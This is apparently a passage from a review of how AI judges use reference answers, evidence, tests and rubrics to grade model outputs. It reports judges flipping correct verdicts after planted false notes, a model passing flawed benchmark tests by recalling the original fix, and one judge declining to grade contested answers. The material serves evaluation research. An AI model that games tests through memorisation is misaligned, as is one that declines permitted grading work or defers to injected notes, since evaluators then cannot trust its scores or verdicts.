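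It is also unclear how well these results apply to students. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, gave four judges a reference solution and a step-by-step rubric for 14 school mathematics problems. The judges marked 224 answers by real students and 224 by models imitating students. Gemini 3 Pro was off by at least two marks on 28.7% of the real answers and 12.8% of the imitations, and the other three judges also did worse on the real ones. A second person marked 50 of the real answers and was always less than two marks away from the first person's mark. But most of Gemini's 64 large errors on real answers were too lenient, such as giving partial credit for missing reasoning, and only 18 involved skipped steps or unusual presentation. Judges may therefore mark real students less accurately without wrongly rejecting more of their valid answers.

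### Following a false reference, or overruling it

Giving the judges false solutions raised their error well above its level with no solution. On five questions worth several marks, all five judges gave zero to an answer that deserved full marks. The judges could have checked the physics, but they mostly followed the false solution.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, seem to find the opposite, that judges ignore references that conflict with their own knowledge. They took about 3,450 factual questions from four datasets and replaced the reference answers with wrong ones. One question asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and the replacement reference is Bing Russell. The answer being judged also names Bing Russell, so a judge that follows its instructions should pass it. The judge marked it wrong because the enemy is Shere Khan.

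The Durham study counts a judge as wrong if it follows a false reference, whereas Lee and colleagues count it as wrong if it doesn't. Their average also combines cases where the answer is true and the reference is false, as at Durham, with cases where both contain the same falsehood. The next table separates these cases, using science questions with randomly chosen wrong references.

| Judge | Rejects a true answer because the reference is false | Accepts a false answer because it matches the reference |
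|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42% | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 23% | 47% |

Most of the contradiction disappears for the two OpenAI models. Both usually rejected a true answer when the reference was false, as the Durham judges did. GPT-4o disregarded the reference mainly when following it would have meant accepting a false answer. It behaved as if an answer had to agree with both the reference and its own knowledge. This is bad for valid but unexpected answers, because a judge that behaves this way rejects an answer that conflicts with the reference even when it knows the answer is true. Qwen 2.5 72B is a real exception, since it accepted the true answer despite the false reference 77% of the time.

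Confidence might explain the rest, since a judge may overrule a reference when it is sure of the answer and defer when it isn't. Several of Lee's results fit this. The gap between true and false references was larger when the false reference named a famous person, about whom a judge presumably knows a lot, and smaller on questions about fast-changing facts. On questions where a judge's own answer had differed from the original reference, the judge graded about equally well whether the reference was the original or its own answer. Judges thus accepted correction when they were probably unsure of their answers, which would also explain why human references helped so much in *No Free Labels*. At Durham, the judges had to return a mark without writing any working, so they may have had no firm result of their own to set against the false one.

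Confidence can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5 presumably knows school science at least as well as GPT-4o, yet it followed false references far more faithfully. Reasoning also had similarly mixed effects in both studies. When the Durham team told DeepSeek-V3.2 to reason step by step before marking, its error with false solutions fell from 0.369 to 0.253. The same kind of instruction made GPT-4o overrule implausible references more often on Lee's science questions. But models trained to reason before they answer showed the opposite effect. DeepSeek's reasoning model had an error of 0.391 with false solutions, slightly worse than the ordinary model. On Lee's science questions with random false references, the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B followed its instructions 85% of the time and the ordinary version 49%. I think confidence affects which references a judge overrules, and training affects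 how readily it overrules any of them. Neither study measured confidence directly, which would mean asking each judge for its answer, and how sure it is, before showing it the reference.

Giving a judge answers known to be correct, together with false references, shows which kind it is. If it rejects nearly all of them, every mistake in the reference list will become a false rejection, so the list needs careful checking. A judge that overrules references may instead reject a correct answer that matches an up-to-date reference, because the judge's own knowledge is out of date. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced this tendency without removing it. On the science questions, the gap in accuracy between true and false references shrank from 49 to 34 percentage points.

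### References that the judge writes itself

When no reference answer is available, a judge can answer the question first and use its own answer as the reference. Lin's team tested this with eleven judges on 21 tasks. On the hard multiple-choice questions, judges graded better this way than by ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but only if they could answer more than half of the questions themselves. The team expects this threshold to differ on other tasks.

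A judge that compares answers strictly with its own will reject every correct answer to a question it got wrong. Suppose the judge answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and the model under test answers 60 correctly. If the judge also got 50 of those 60 right, it accepts those 50 answers and rejects the other 10, a false rejection rate of 17%. It may also accept some wrong answers where both models made the same mistake. Lin and colleagues acknowledge the risk of penalising correct answers in this way.

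In the 10 rejected answers, the model under test relied on correct information that the judge lacked. The better a model is compared with its judge, the more of its correct answers are rejected for this reason, so the method hides the kind of progress a benchmark is supposed to detect.

Krumdick's results on choosing between two answers show the same weakness. On questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, its kappa was 0.30 with no reference and 0.16 with its own answer as the reference. Three of the other four judges also got worse and one stayed the same, although most of the changes were small. When the judges graded one answer at a time, the effect was mixed, and two of the five improved. Judges were also more likely to pass their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, especially when they had no reference or one they had written themselves. A self-written reference is therefore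 safest when someone has checked it.

### Where a legal judge parted from human graders

In law, even the conclusion may be open to argument. *BenGER* gives its judge, GPT-5.4-mini, a model solution and instructs it to give comparable credit to defensible alternatives. The paper compares the judge with human graders on 45 solutions to 15 German cases. Three people graded each solution without being told where it came from.

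On average, the judge was almost exactly as harsh as the human graders, with a difference of 0.01 points on a 100-point scale. Its mark for a single solution typically differed from the human average by about 11 points, which is fairly good given that the highest and lowest human marks for a solution were 24 points apart on average. The remaining disagreement was concentrated in presentation, including terminology and formal correctness, and in outcomes that a solution had reached by a different path from the model solution's. Valid but unexpected answers would fall into the second group. The near-zero average difference does not show that the judge marked them fairly, since harsh marks for unusual solutions and generous marks for ordinary ones can cancel out.

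The cause doesn't seem to be that the judge favours text resembling the reference solution. The more wording a solution shared with the reference, the lower the judge marked it relative to the human graders, with correlations between −0.43 and −0.54. However, people gave those solutions high marks, so a judge that bunches its marks towards the middle would produce the same pattern. The judge also agreed less with people about whether the result was correct when a model had written the solution (a correlation of 0.62, against 0.76 for human-written ones), but there were only 15 model-written solutions, so that difference could be chance. Since the judge always had the reference solution, the comparison can't show whether it would have treated other approaches more fairly without one.

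### Making a reference less narrow

The most straightforward remedy is to state a tolerance, which the Durham prompt didn't do. The rejected answer of 9.361 yards is within 0.4% of the textbook's 9.4. In another question, about the force on a cork in a jug of wine, GPT-3.5 calculated the force on the wrong area and got 5,882 newtons, which is 2.1% away from the correct 5,760. All five judges gave it full marks even when they had the solution. A tolerance of 1% would accept the first answer and reject the second, while 3% would accept both. A percentage makes little sense for the library question, so the guide could instead accept anything within, say, a factor of three of the reference. The Durham team didn't repeat the marking with tolerances, so the benefit is a prediction. Tolerances can also cause errors. In the rule-based checkers that Xin tested, a fixed proportional tolerance accepted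 wrong whole numbers once they were large enough.

Giving the judge several reference answers works well if the valid answers form a short list, like the woods in the toy question. But each added reference is also one more that a wrong answer might resemble. The experiments in *No Free Labels*, at Durham and in *BenGER* used one reference per question, so they don't show how much a second would help. If the list is incomplete, retrieved facts can fill some of the gaps.

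The closest evidence comes from another part of the Durham study, in which judges marked 55 sets of short physics essays. With general guidance on content, the judges' average mark differed from the human average by about 13 points out of 100. Adding five sets of example essays with their human marks cut the gap to about 3. But the judges got no better at telling good essays from poor ones, and their ranking had almost no correlation with the human one (0.03). The examples had marks between 12.2 and 14.2 out of 20, so the judges could get close to the human average by giving every set about 13. The human markers hardly agreed on the ranking either, so this was a poor test of whether examples can improve a judge's ranking. Still, the result shows that a judge given marked examples can look more accurate just because it has learned which marks are common.

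References that use different methods should help most with derivations and arguments. If one reference finds the speed of a falling ball from conservation of energy and another from the equations of motion, the judge can see that the choice of method doesn't matter. Two versions of the same derivation would not show this. The studies discussed here did not test the idea, but a simple test would be to count how many correct answers using a third method the judge rejects with one reference and with two.

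Disagreement between several judges can also reveal a doubtful mark. In the Durham questions without solutions, sending the 20% of answers with the widest spread of marks to a person would have removed 59% of the total error, assuming the person marked them correctly. This method can't catch an answer that every judge rejects, so it would have missed the most serious false rejections.

The last remedy is to label the reference as one acceptable answer. Both Durham and *BenGER* told the judge it could credit alternatives, but neither compared this with a prompt that lacked that instruction. The Durham results show that the instruction isn't enough, at least when the same prompt also calls for strict marking. A clearer prompt would specify which parts of the reference an answer must match, such as the final value and its unit, and which can differ, such as the method and wording.

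Even when the prompt clearly allows answers that the reference doesn't contain, the judge has to decide for itself whether such an answer is right. Judges without a usable reference do this badly on questions they can't answer, so permission to accept alternatives is most useful where the judge knows the subject well. On other subjects, the judge needs something to check the alternative against.

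## Giving the judge evidence to check against

An encyclopedia article, a contract, a set of software tests or a proof checker can show that an answer is correct even if the reference doesn't include it. How fair this evidence is to unexpected answers depends on who chose it and what answer they had in mind.

### FactForm, step by step

FactForm, the grader that Feng and colleagues built for short factual answers, combines a reference list with evidence from Wikipedia. It gathers the evidence before processing the answer. A language model writes up to three search queries from the question alone. A program then collects about 4,000 characters of passages from up to six of the resulting pages, favouring paragraphs that share words with the question and the queries. The model condenses these passages into a note of at most six sentences, which should include every acceptable answer they support.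 If the passages don't settle the question, the model records that instead.

The judge receives the question, the references, the note and the answer, and fills in a form in a fixed order:

1. Does the answer commit to one candidate, offer several, or give none?
2. Is it the same as a reference, more specific, less specific, only part of what the question asked for, or different?
3. If it doesn't match a reference, does the note support it, contradict it or leave it open?
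4. If it is different and the note leaves it open, is it correct according to the judge's own knowledge?
5. Does it make a false statement about the very thing the question asks?

A program then converts the judge's choices into a score.

| Path through the form | Score |
|---|---|
| No answer | 0 |
| Several candidates, no choice between them | 0.25 |
| Same as a reference, or more specific | 1 |
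| No match, note supports the answer | 1 |
| No match, note contradicts the answer | 0 |
| Less specific than the references, note leaves it open | 0.85 |
| Part of what the question asked for, note leaves it open | 0.6 |
| Different, note leaves it open, judge believes it correct | 0.75 |
| Different, note leaves it open, judge unsure | 0.5 |
| Different, note leaves it open, judge believes it incorrect | 0 |

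A false statement about what was asked multiplies this score by 0.25. The judge also estimates the probability that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer. This estimate makes up 10% of the final score, mainly to rank answers that took the same path.

A judge with only the outdated references, which name Cleveland, rejected the answer "The largest city in Ohio is Columbus". The answer commits to one city, which differs from the one in the references. With the note, which supports Columbus, the judge skips the question about its own knowledge. It finds no false statement, and the form score is 1. The final scores in two runs were 1.000 and 0.999.

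Two other answers from the same test show how this can fail. One question was which number on the Beaufort wind scale equates to a gale. The reference was 8 and the answer was 9, but the judge gave the wrong answer 0.98 because a loosely worded note described a gale as spanning forces 8 and 9. Another question was which team has the nickname "Black Caps". The reference was New Zealand's national cricket team, and the answer was "New Zealand Cricket". The human annotators accepted it, but the judge gave it 0.02 because it treated the answer as meaning something other than the team and the note as contradicting it.

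### How much the evidence contributed

In the audit described earlier, FactForm had a balanced error (the average of its strict and lenient error rates) of 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best of the eight other graders. It rejected fewer correct answers than the judges given only references, with a strict error of 0.082 against their 0.161 to 0.198. But it accepted more wrong answers than the strictest of those judges, with a lenient error of 0.073 against 0.027.

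The team also ran FactForm without its note and gave the note to the other judges. This helps show where the improvement came from.

| Grader | False rejections | False acceptances | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-or-incorrect judge, references only | 0.198 | 0.027 | 0.112 |
| Same judge, references and note | 0.184 | about 0.01 | 0.095 |
| Five-point judge, references only | 0.161 | 0.071 | 0.116 |
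| Same judge, references and note | 0.125 | about 0.07 | 0.096 |
| FactForm without the note | 0.115 | about 0.06 | 0.087 |
| FactForm | 0.082 | 0.073 | 0.077 |

More than half of the drop in false rejections, from 0.161 to 0.115, came without any retrieved evidence, and the note accounts for the rest. The version without a note still let the judge use its own knowledge when an answer differed from the references, which the reference-only prompts forbid.

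Simply adding the note to a judge's prompt was less effective. The correct-or-incorrect judge still rejected nearly as many correct answers as without it, and used the note mostly to catch wrong ones. In another test, the judge got FactForm's note and the same rules in words, but returned a single probability instead of filling in the form. Its strict error was 0.114, hardly better than FactForm's without a note. Evidence seems to prevent more wrongful rejections of unexpected answers when the procedure specifies what to do if the evidence and the reference disagree.

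An earlier experiment in the same study included a small sample of 26 answers that were correct but missing from the references, drawn from the answers used to develop FactForm. Other AI judges gave these answers average scores of about 0.3 when given only the references, and between 0.65 and 0.78 when given retrieved facts.

The extra work is not always worthwhile. On answers that EVOUNA's reference-based labels mark as correct, the correct-or-incorrect judge had a lower balanced error than FactForm (0.192 against 0.244). FactForm's advantage came from answers that those labels mark as incorrect, where its error was 0.156 and the error of the reference-only judges was at least 0.316. FactForm also cost about four times as much, though still only a third of a cent per answer.

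The advantage also depended on the model. With GPT-6.1 Terra as the judge instead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, FactForm had a balanced error of 0.071 on the 285 answers that every grader scored, while the reference-only judges had 0.050 or 0.051. The intervals for these differences include zero, and Terra declined to grade many of the contested answers under the simpler prompts. Still, a team using a different model can't assume it will see the improvement in the table.

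### Searching before or after seeing the answer

FactForm leaves the answer out of the search so that a wrong answer can't bias the evidence towards itself. The judge can therefore use one note for every answer to the same question.

The disadvantage is that the search may find nothing about an answer nobody foresaw. According to 212 of FactForm's 998 notes, the passages did not settle the question. A note can also be incomplete, like the toy association's list, which leaves out maple. The judge should then treat maple as an open question and rely on its own knowledge, but a careless judge may conclude that the note rules maple out. In Feng's audit, people judged that about 9% of the answers supposedly contradicted by the note were correct.

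A search based only on the question can still favour the expected answer. FactForm's prompt lets the model put a likely answer into its queries, so a model that rates beech as likely may search for beech toys. Some search systems also favour likely answers. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) tested eight dense retrievers, which rank passages by comparing numerical representations of their meaning with that of the query. Given pairs of sentences that differed only in the answer, the retrievers favoured the answer their underlying model rated more likely in 62.5% to 94.6% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference.

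The less likely answer in these pairs was often false, and in those cases preferring the other one did no harm. But the team also tested the retrievers on real questions with several correct answers, and all eight tended to rank evidence for the familiar answer above evidence for the others. FactForm uses keyword search and word overlap, so the result applies to it only by analogy. A similar grader built with a dense retriever would probably have notes that miss unusual answers more often than common ones.

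The alternative is to search for the answer itself. Searching for maple toys will probably show whether toymakers use maple. But searching for pine toys will also turn up plenty of them, and a judge that stops there will accept pine, which is a softwood. The searcher has to look for what could make the answer wrong, so in this case it has to check whether pine is a hardwood.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, show that a suggested answer can easily distort a search. They asked models questions about fictional people and events and gave them a small collection of documents to search. In one condition, the user first suggested a wrong answer and asked the model to check it. Accuracy fell by 15 to 44 percentage points in six of the nine models compared, while three Claude models showed no detectable effect.

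The affected models went wrong at different stages. GPT-5.6 Luna's searches found documents supporting the right answer 55.5 points less often, partly because its queries repeated the name the user suggested and the search tool matched words. Qwen3-Next usually found such documents but opened them less often. MiniMax M2.5 usually opened them, but repeated the wrong suggestion in 45% of the cases where it did. When the user suggested the correct answer, accuracy generally rose.

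These models were answering questions rather than grading, but a judge that searches for a candidate's answer is in much the same position. If the results carry over, searching for that answer would help the judge confirm it whether it is right or wrong, which would reduce false rejections but increase false acceptances. The size of each effect would depend on the model.

A judge can also start with a bias against the answer. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files to check another model's work. In one task, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had arrived in the new one, but still failed the work because its prompt included a false note that an expert had found some requirements unmet. Across four judges and five sets of tasks, notes like this overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts.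 On four of the five sets, it was easier to make the judges fail correct work than pass flawed work.

In 67% to 75% of their harmful reversals, the two Claude judges found the right evidence and reached the right conclusion, then deferred to the note. Better search tools would not fix that. Telling a judge that the answer failed to match the reference might have a similar effect, although the experiment did not test this. A prudent design would let the step that gathers evidence see the answer but not any earlier verdict on it.

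None of these experiments compares the two kinds of search on the same answers, so the evidence for choosing between them is indirect. A sensible compromise is to start with a note based on the question and search for the specific answer only if the note doesn't settle whether it is valid. The second search should look for evidence on both sides. A prompt in *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) makes the judge record the passages for and against a candidate answer before it decides.

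Such instructions help some models but can hurt others. When Xiao and Yu told models to look for evidence against their leading hypothesis, accuracy rose by 30 points for GLM-5 and 23 for Qwen3-Next, but fell by 10.5 for MiniMax. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that some judges listed evidence on both sides of a claim and then gave a one-sided verdict, although their instructions allowed a neutral one. A team with labelled answers can run both kinds of search on them and compare false rejections and false acceptances separately.

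### Checking claim by claim

A reference is unlikely to include every correct claim that a long answer might make. Checking each claim against a source avoids penalising a true claim just because the reference omits it. This method comes from research on whether long texts by language models are factual. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) splits a text into small facts and measures the share that a knowledge source supports. Wei et al. (2024) used web searches to check individual facts. Because these searches start from the answer, they may favour evidence that supports it.

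*LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to questions about contracts. The researchers, from Amazon and the legal software company Robin AI, interviewed four lawyers about how they review an answer and modelled their judge on the replies. The judge splits the answer into separate points, labels each one correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and lists any important points the answer left out. It needs the contract but no reference answer.

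One question is about the payment terms in a service agreement. According to the answer, the terms depend on a schedule in the statement of services, and invoices are due within 45 days unless the order form specifies otherwise. The judge labels the schedule and the 45 days correct, and the order form exception irrelevant. It also lists one point missing from the answer, that the supplier may suspend services if payment is late.

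The method then calculates correctness as the number of correct points divided by the number of correct and incorrect points, which is 2/2 here. Precision, which penalises irrelevant points, is 2/3, and so is recall, which penalises missing ones. The relevance score combines precision and recall, so it is only 0.67 out of 1 even though the answer contains no errors.

The deduction is debatable because the exception for the order form limits when the 45 days apply, and a careful lawyer might consider it essential. Splitting the answer made this qualification look like an unrelated extra. To decide what is missing, the judge also needs some idea of a complete answer, which can act as an unwritten reference answer.

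People disagree about relevance too. Two lawyers graded 150 answers, first on a five-point scale and then point by point. Their agreement rose from 0.77 to 0.88 on correctness, but only from 0.53 to 0.54 on relevance. A team that wants to protect unexpected answers could therefore grade on correctness and treat irrelevant and missing points as comments for a human reviewer.

LeMAJ's correctness scores correlated at 0.70 with lawyers' scores on public contracts, but only at 0.26 on the company's own data. The other judges without references had correlations close to zero on both. Over 90% of the answers were entirely correct, so a few verdicts can change these correlations a lot. The team had also added 20 wrong or partly wrong answers to the 150 public ones. The judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now old. Correlations also don't show how many correct answers the judge rejected.

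A case file or contract may be too long to give a judge in full. In an experiment in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), access to the source raised a judge's recall, the share of real problems it flagged, by 0.322. With only the relevant sentences, the judge kept 98% of the recall it had with the whole source. When it received a graph of the evidence written out as text, its recall rose further, but it raised 5.5 times as many false alarms as with the full source. Short extracts in the original wording therefore look like a good default, as long as they include the passages that support an unusual answer.

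Asking the judge to quote a passage for each verdict makes errors easier to find. Nagl warns, however, that a quotation shows only that the passage exists, not that the passage satisfies the criterion. A contract can be enough to check when an invoice is due, but deciding whether a legal argument about an ambiguous clause is defensible often requires statutes, cases or commentary that represent more than one view.

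### When tests act as a hidden reference

Software tests can also favour one answer. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks taken from the histories of open-source Python projects, rejected working repairs that lacked the function name `get_annotation`. For each task, the model is given a description of the problem and the code from before the original repair, but not the tests, which come with that repair.

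In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. In the audit mentioned earlier, at least six software engineers had reviewed each of the 138 tasks, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced details of the original code. In another 18.8%, they tested functions that the description never mentioned, and the remaining 5.1% had other problems. One task in the second group describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but the original programmer had repaired three. The hidden tests check all three repairs, so a model that follows the description exactly fails.

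The audit covered tasks that were hard for o3, so 59.4% isn't the rate for the whole benchmark. That percentage represents 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500 even if all the others are sound. Epoch AI, a research institute, had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were invalid. It notes that its estimate depends on how strict the criteria are, so it may have used looser ones than the audit did.

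OpenAI also found that a model could pass a flawed test if it had memorized the original repair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django, the software being repaired, had probably added this parameter around version 4.1. Tests like this reject valid solutions that differ from the reference solution, which gives an advantage to models that have seen it.

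SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement and later rejected, also takes its tasks from project histories. OpenAI points out that programmers write the tests in those histories to check one specific change, not to define what any correct solution must do. Engineers judged 249 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to be broken, and a separate review with AI agents found 200 broken tasks. Besides tests so strict that they rejected complete repairs, the benchmark had tests so weak that incomplete repairs could pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks.

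More tests can reduce false acceptances, but they can also add false rejections. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers. In one study, about 15% of a model's programs passed the original tests of the MBPP coding benchmark but failed an extended set. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong. In another study, 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote for software repairs were defective and rejected even the original repair.

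To check the tests, the team can have several programmers or models solve the task without seeing the original solution, then run the tests on all their programs. If a working program fails, either the test is too narrow or the description is missing a requirement. A test that calls a function by name is fair only if the task gives that name. The team should also run the tests on deliberately incomplete programs, which should fail.

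Formal proofs come closest to evidence that favours no particular answer. A proof checker such as Lean accepts any valid proof of a statement, however unusual the method. But it checks only the formal statement it is given, as Gupta and Joshi explain, and that statement may not match the intended problem. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that subtracting 1 from a whole number and then adding 1 gives the original number. If the formal statement uses Lean's natural numbers, which have no negatives, then 0 − 1 is 0, and adding 1 gives 1, not the original 0. The formal statement is therefore false, and even a correct proof of the intended problem cannot pass.

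An audit of five formal benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them with mechanical proofs. Some statements were impossible to prove, which lowers scores, and others were vacuous (trivially true), which raises scores. Before using a statement for grading, its author can use the checker to try to prove the statement's negation or derive a contradiction from its assumptions alone. If either attempt succeeds, the statement needs correcting.

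A person or a program must first translate answers written in ordinary prose into the formal language. One automatic system that does this had a precision of 84.5%, so about one in six of the answers it accepted was wrong. Such a system can also reject a correct answer because it fails to translate it or find the proof, so a failed attempt should count as a missing verdict, not a wrong answer.

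## Giving the judge criteria but no answer

Some work has no answer key. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had practising lawyers grade model-written answers to 30 commercial law tasks. One type of task is to revise an indemnification clause (a promise to cover someone's losses) to favour the client more. Many redrafts would do that, but a judge that compares them with one lawyer's version may mark down valid redrafts that differ from it. Criteria can instead describe what the clause must achieve, such as limiting what the client might have to pay, without prescribing the wording.

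*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* has some evidence for this argument and some against applying it everywhere. A judge checking 310 summaries for errors flagged more correct sentences when it was given a reference, but the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods (p = 0.047 and p = 0.133). In another test, where a correct answer simply repeats the reference, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.919 with the reference and 0.645 with neither the reference nor any supporting facts (guessing would score 0.5). The paper concludes that a reference helps when only one answer is acceptable and does harm when it is one of many.

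### Criteria that contain the answer

People call any scoring guide divided into criteria a rubric, including guides that give the answer away. The toy question shows the difference.

| Criteria | Example | What happens to "elm" |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | "The answer is accurate and relevant" | Passes if the judge thinks to check whether toymakers use elm, and knows that they do |
| Task-specific, without the answer | "Names a hardwood commonly used for toys" | Passes if the judge knows that elm is one |
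| Task-specific, with the answer | "Names beech" | Fails |

If a criterion names beech as the answer, the judge will reject elm just as it would with a reference answer. Many rubrics in published experiments contain at least part of the answer. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) counts the official answer as part of the rubric. The judge in *BenGER* scores general qualities such as completeness, but the points it gives for correct results depend partly on a model solution.

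Other rubrics are harder to classify. *GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) gave judges schemes that list the points for each element of a law answer. One of its cases concerns a ban on feeding pigeons, which a city council adopted without having put it on the meeting's agenda. A criterion could ask for a discussion of whether this makes the ban invalid, which leaves the conclusion open, or it could require the conclusion that the ban is invalid. A simple check is to show the criteria to someone who has not solved the problem. If that person can write down the expected answer, the judge effectively has a reference.

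### Leniency without an answer

Judges with no answer to compare against tend to give too much credit. Kranti and Vajjala (2026) found this in three languages in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*. In the most affected setting, adding a reference to the prompt reversed 85% of the judges' correct-or-incorrect verdicts, and the new verdicts generally agreed with human labels on a sample.

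*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of error on a task with many valid answers. Fourteen models commented on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, and people labelled the comments from six of the models as valid or invalid. All 14 models then judged the comments without a list of valid ones, so they had to work out whether each comment was right from the assignment and the student's program.

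Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, a judge with exactly those rates would agree with the human labels about 91% of the time. Its Youden's J, which is 0 for an uninformative judge, would be only 0.21. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments (53.5%) but also rejected the most valid ones (16.2%). That gives it a higher J, 0.37, but lower agreement with the human labels, about 82%.

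Most of these judges accept nearly everything, so their low rate of false rejections doesn't show that they recognise unusual answers. Combining the judges helped a little. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid comments, while a rule that rejected a comment when at least four judges objected caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones.

Numerical ratings show a similar tendency. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges and found that their ratings bunched near the top of the scale and changed from one run to the next. The paper attributes this to most responses looking good in isolation. This suggests that judges will miss subtle faults more often than obvious ones, as Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. Without references, judges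 were unreliable at spotting safety problems in financial advice but better at spotting overt harms such as violence.

Lin's experiment shows how much of this an official answer can prevent. Six inexpensive judges, versions of GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 at different levels of reasoning effort, graded answers to questions from Taiwanese national exams. On 12 of the questions, they graded once with the full rubric, once with only the official answer, and once with neither the answer nor the criteria. Reliability, which Lin measured as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than between judges, was 0.880 with the full rubric, 0.888 with the official answer alone and 0.628 with neither. Removing both also raised scores by 7.4% of full marks.

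Lin concludes that nearly all the benefit comes from the official answer. The experiment supports this for judges that have the answer, since adding criteria gave them no measurable benefit. But no condition gave judges criteria without the official answer, so the experiment does not show how well criteria work alone. It also provides little evidence about open-ended writing. Three of the 12 questions were essays with no official answer to remove, and the judges gave the six models' essays almost the same scores whatever guidance they had.

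The loss was smallest on questions that the judges could solve themselves. Without guidance, they still separated strong and weak answers to a mathematics question and a civics question as well as before. On questions that they could check only against the official answer, the spread of scores shrank to about a third of its previous size. Krumdick and colleagues also found that a judge's performance depended on whether it could answer the question itself.

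People did not mark the answers, so some of the higher scores may have gone to valid answers that differed from the official one, rather than to wrong answers. Judges with no guidance were more generous overall, but they still took marks off answers known to be correct. When Lin included the official answers as an extra set to grade, these judges gave them only 0.957 of full marks on average.

### Generic and task-specific criteria

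AI judges grade legal answers poorly without guidance on the particular case. Wendlinger and colleagues asked versions of Llama 3 and Mixtral to grade German criminal-law answers without a sample solution or a rubric. The best correlation with the human grades was about 0.058, and some were negative. Neither partial credit nor step-by-step reasoning helped, and the researchers concluded that the task was too complex for language models.

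Al Zubaer's team, which includes Wendlinger, tried again with 27 models on the same 71 criminal-law answers and on 16 answers to the pigeon case. Each model graded the answers with four different amounts of guidance. The table shows agreement with the human grades as quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises larger disagreements more heavily. The first figure in each cell is for criminal law and the second is for public law.

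| Judge | Minimal instructions | Grading scheme | Sample solution | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.31 / 0.58 | 0.56 / 0.85 | 0.39 / 0.79 | 0.60 / 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.16 / 0.57 | 0.48 / 0.86 | 0.43 / 0.68 | 0.57 / 0.88 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.31 / 0.36 | 0.30 / 0.69 | 0.47 / 0.62 | 0.43 / 0.87 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.07 / 0.11 | 0.27 / 0.71 | 0.21 / 0.42 | 0.35 / 0.79 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.18 / 0.60 | 0.15 / 0.40 | 0.15 / 0.47 | 0.09 / 0.36 |
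| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.07 / 0.18 | 0.03 / 0.12 | 0.06 / 0.17 |

The earlier near-zero result seems to have come from both a weak model and a lack of guidance. Llama 3.3 did badly even with full guidance, but the stronger models improved a great deal when told what the case required. In public law, GPT-5 with both kinds of guidance agreed with the instructor as well as human assistants did (0.91).

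For most of these judges, the grading scheme helped more than the sample solution. That seems to conflict with Lin's finding that criteria add nothing to an official answer. One likely reason is that most of Lin's questions with official answers were short, so the answer itself shows much of what deserves credit. A sample solution to a legal case shows what earns full marks, but the judge needs the scheme to see how many points a half-correct analysis should get. The studies also differ because Lin measured agreement between AI judges, while Al Zubaer's team measured agreement with people.

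The scheme lists the expected elements, so its results are not clear evidence for giving criteria without an answer. Some of the improvement may also come from the instructor's general guidance on grading, which every prompt except the minimal one included. The comparison covers only two cases. GPT-5.1 got worse with every addition, and in criminal law the scheme did not help GPT-5.2, so the guidance is worth testing on the model that will do the grading.

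A study of American law-school exams also supports task-specific criteria. Cope and colleagues, whose work Nagl reviews, had GPT-5 grade 205 answers from four finals. Its grades correlated with the professors' at 0.66 to 0.80 without a rubric and at 0.78 to 0.93 with the professor's rubric.

Generic criteria leave each grader to decide what matters in a particular case. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), the Thai bar-exam study mentioned earlier, the three examiners used general quality tiers and gave the same answer 1, 7 and 8 points. The answer reached an acceptable conclusion but did not cite the code's section on good faith. The examiner who gave 1 point thought that section was decisive. Three AI judges noticed the same omission, placed the answer in a tier for correct results with acceptable reasoning, and gave it 5.5 or 6 points. A task-specific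 criterion could have set in advance how many points to deduct for omitting the section.

Outside law, the best-known use of task-specific criteria is HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with 48,562 different yes-or-no criteria. Nagl reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. That comparison covers 34 "consensus criteria", so it is little evidence of how well GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians on the thousands of others.

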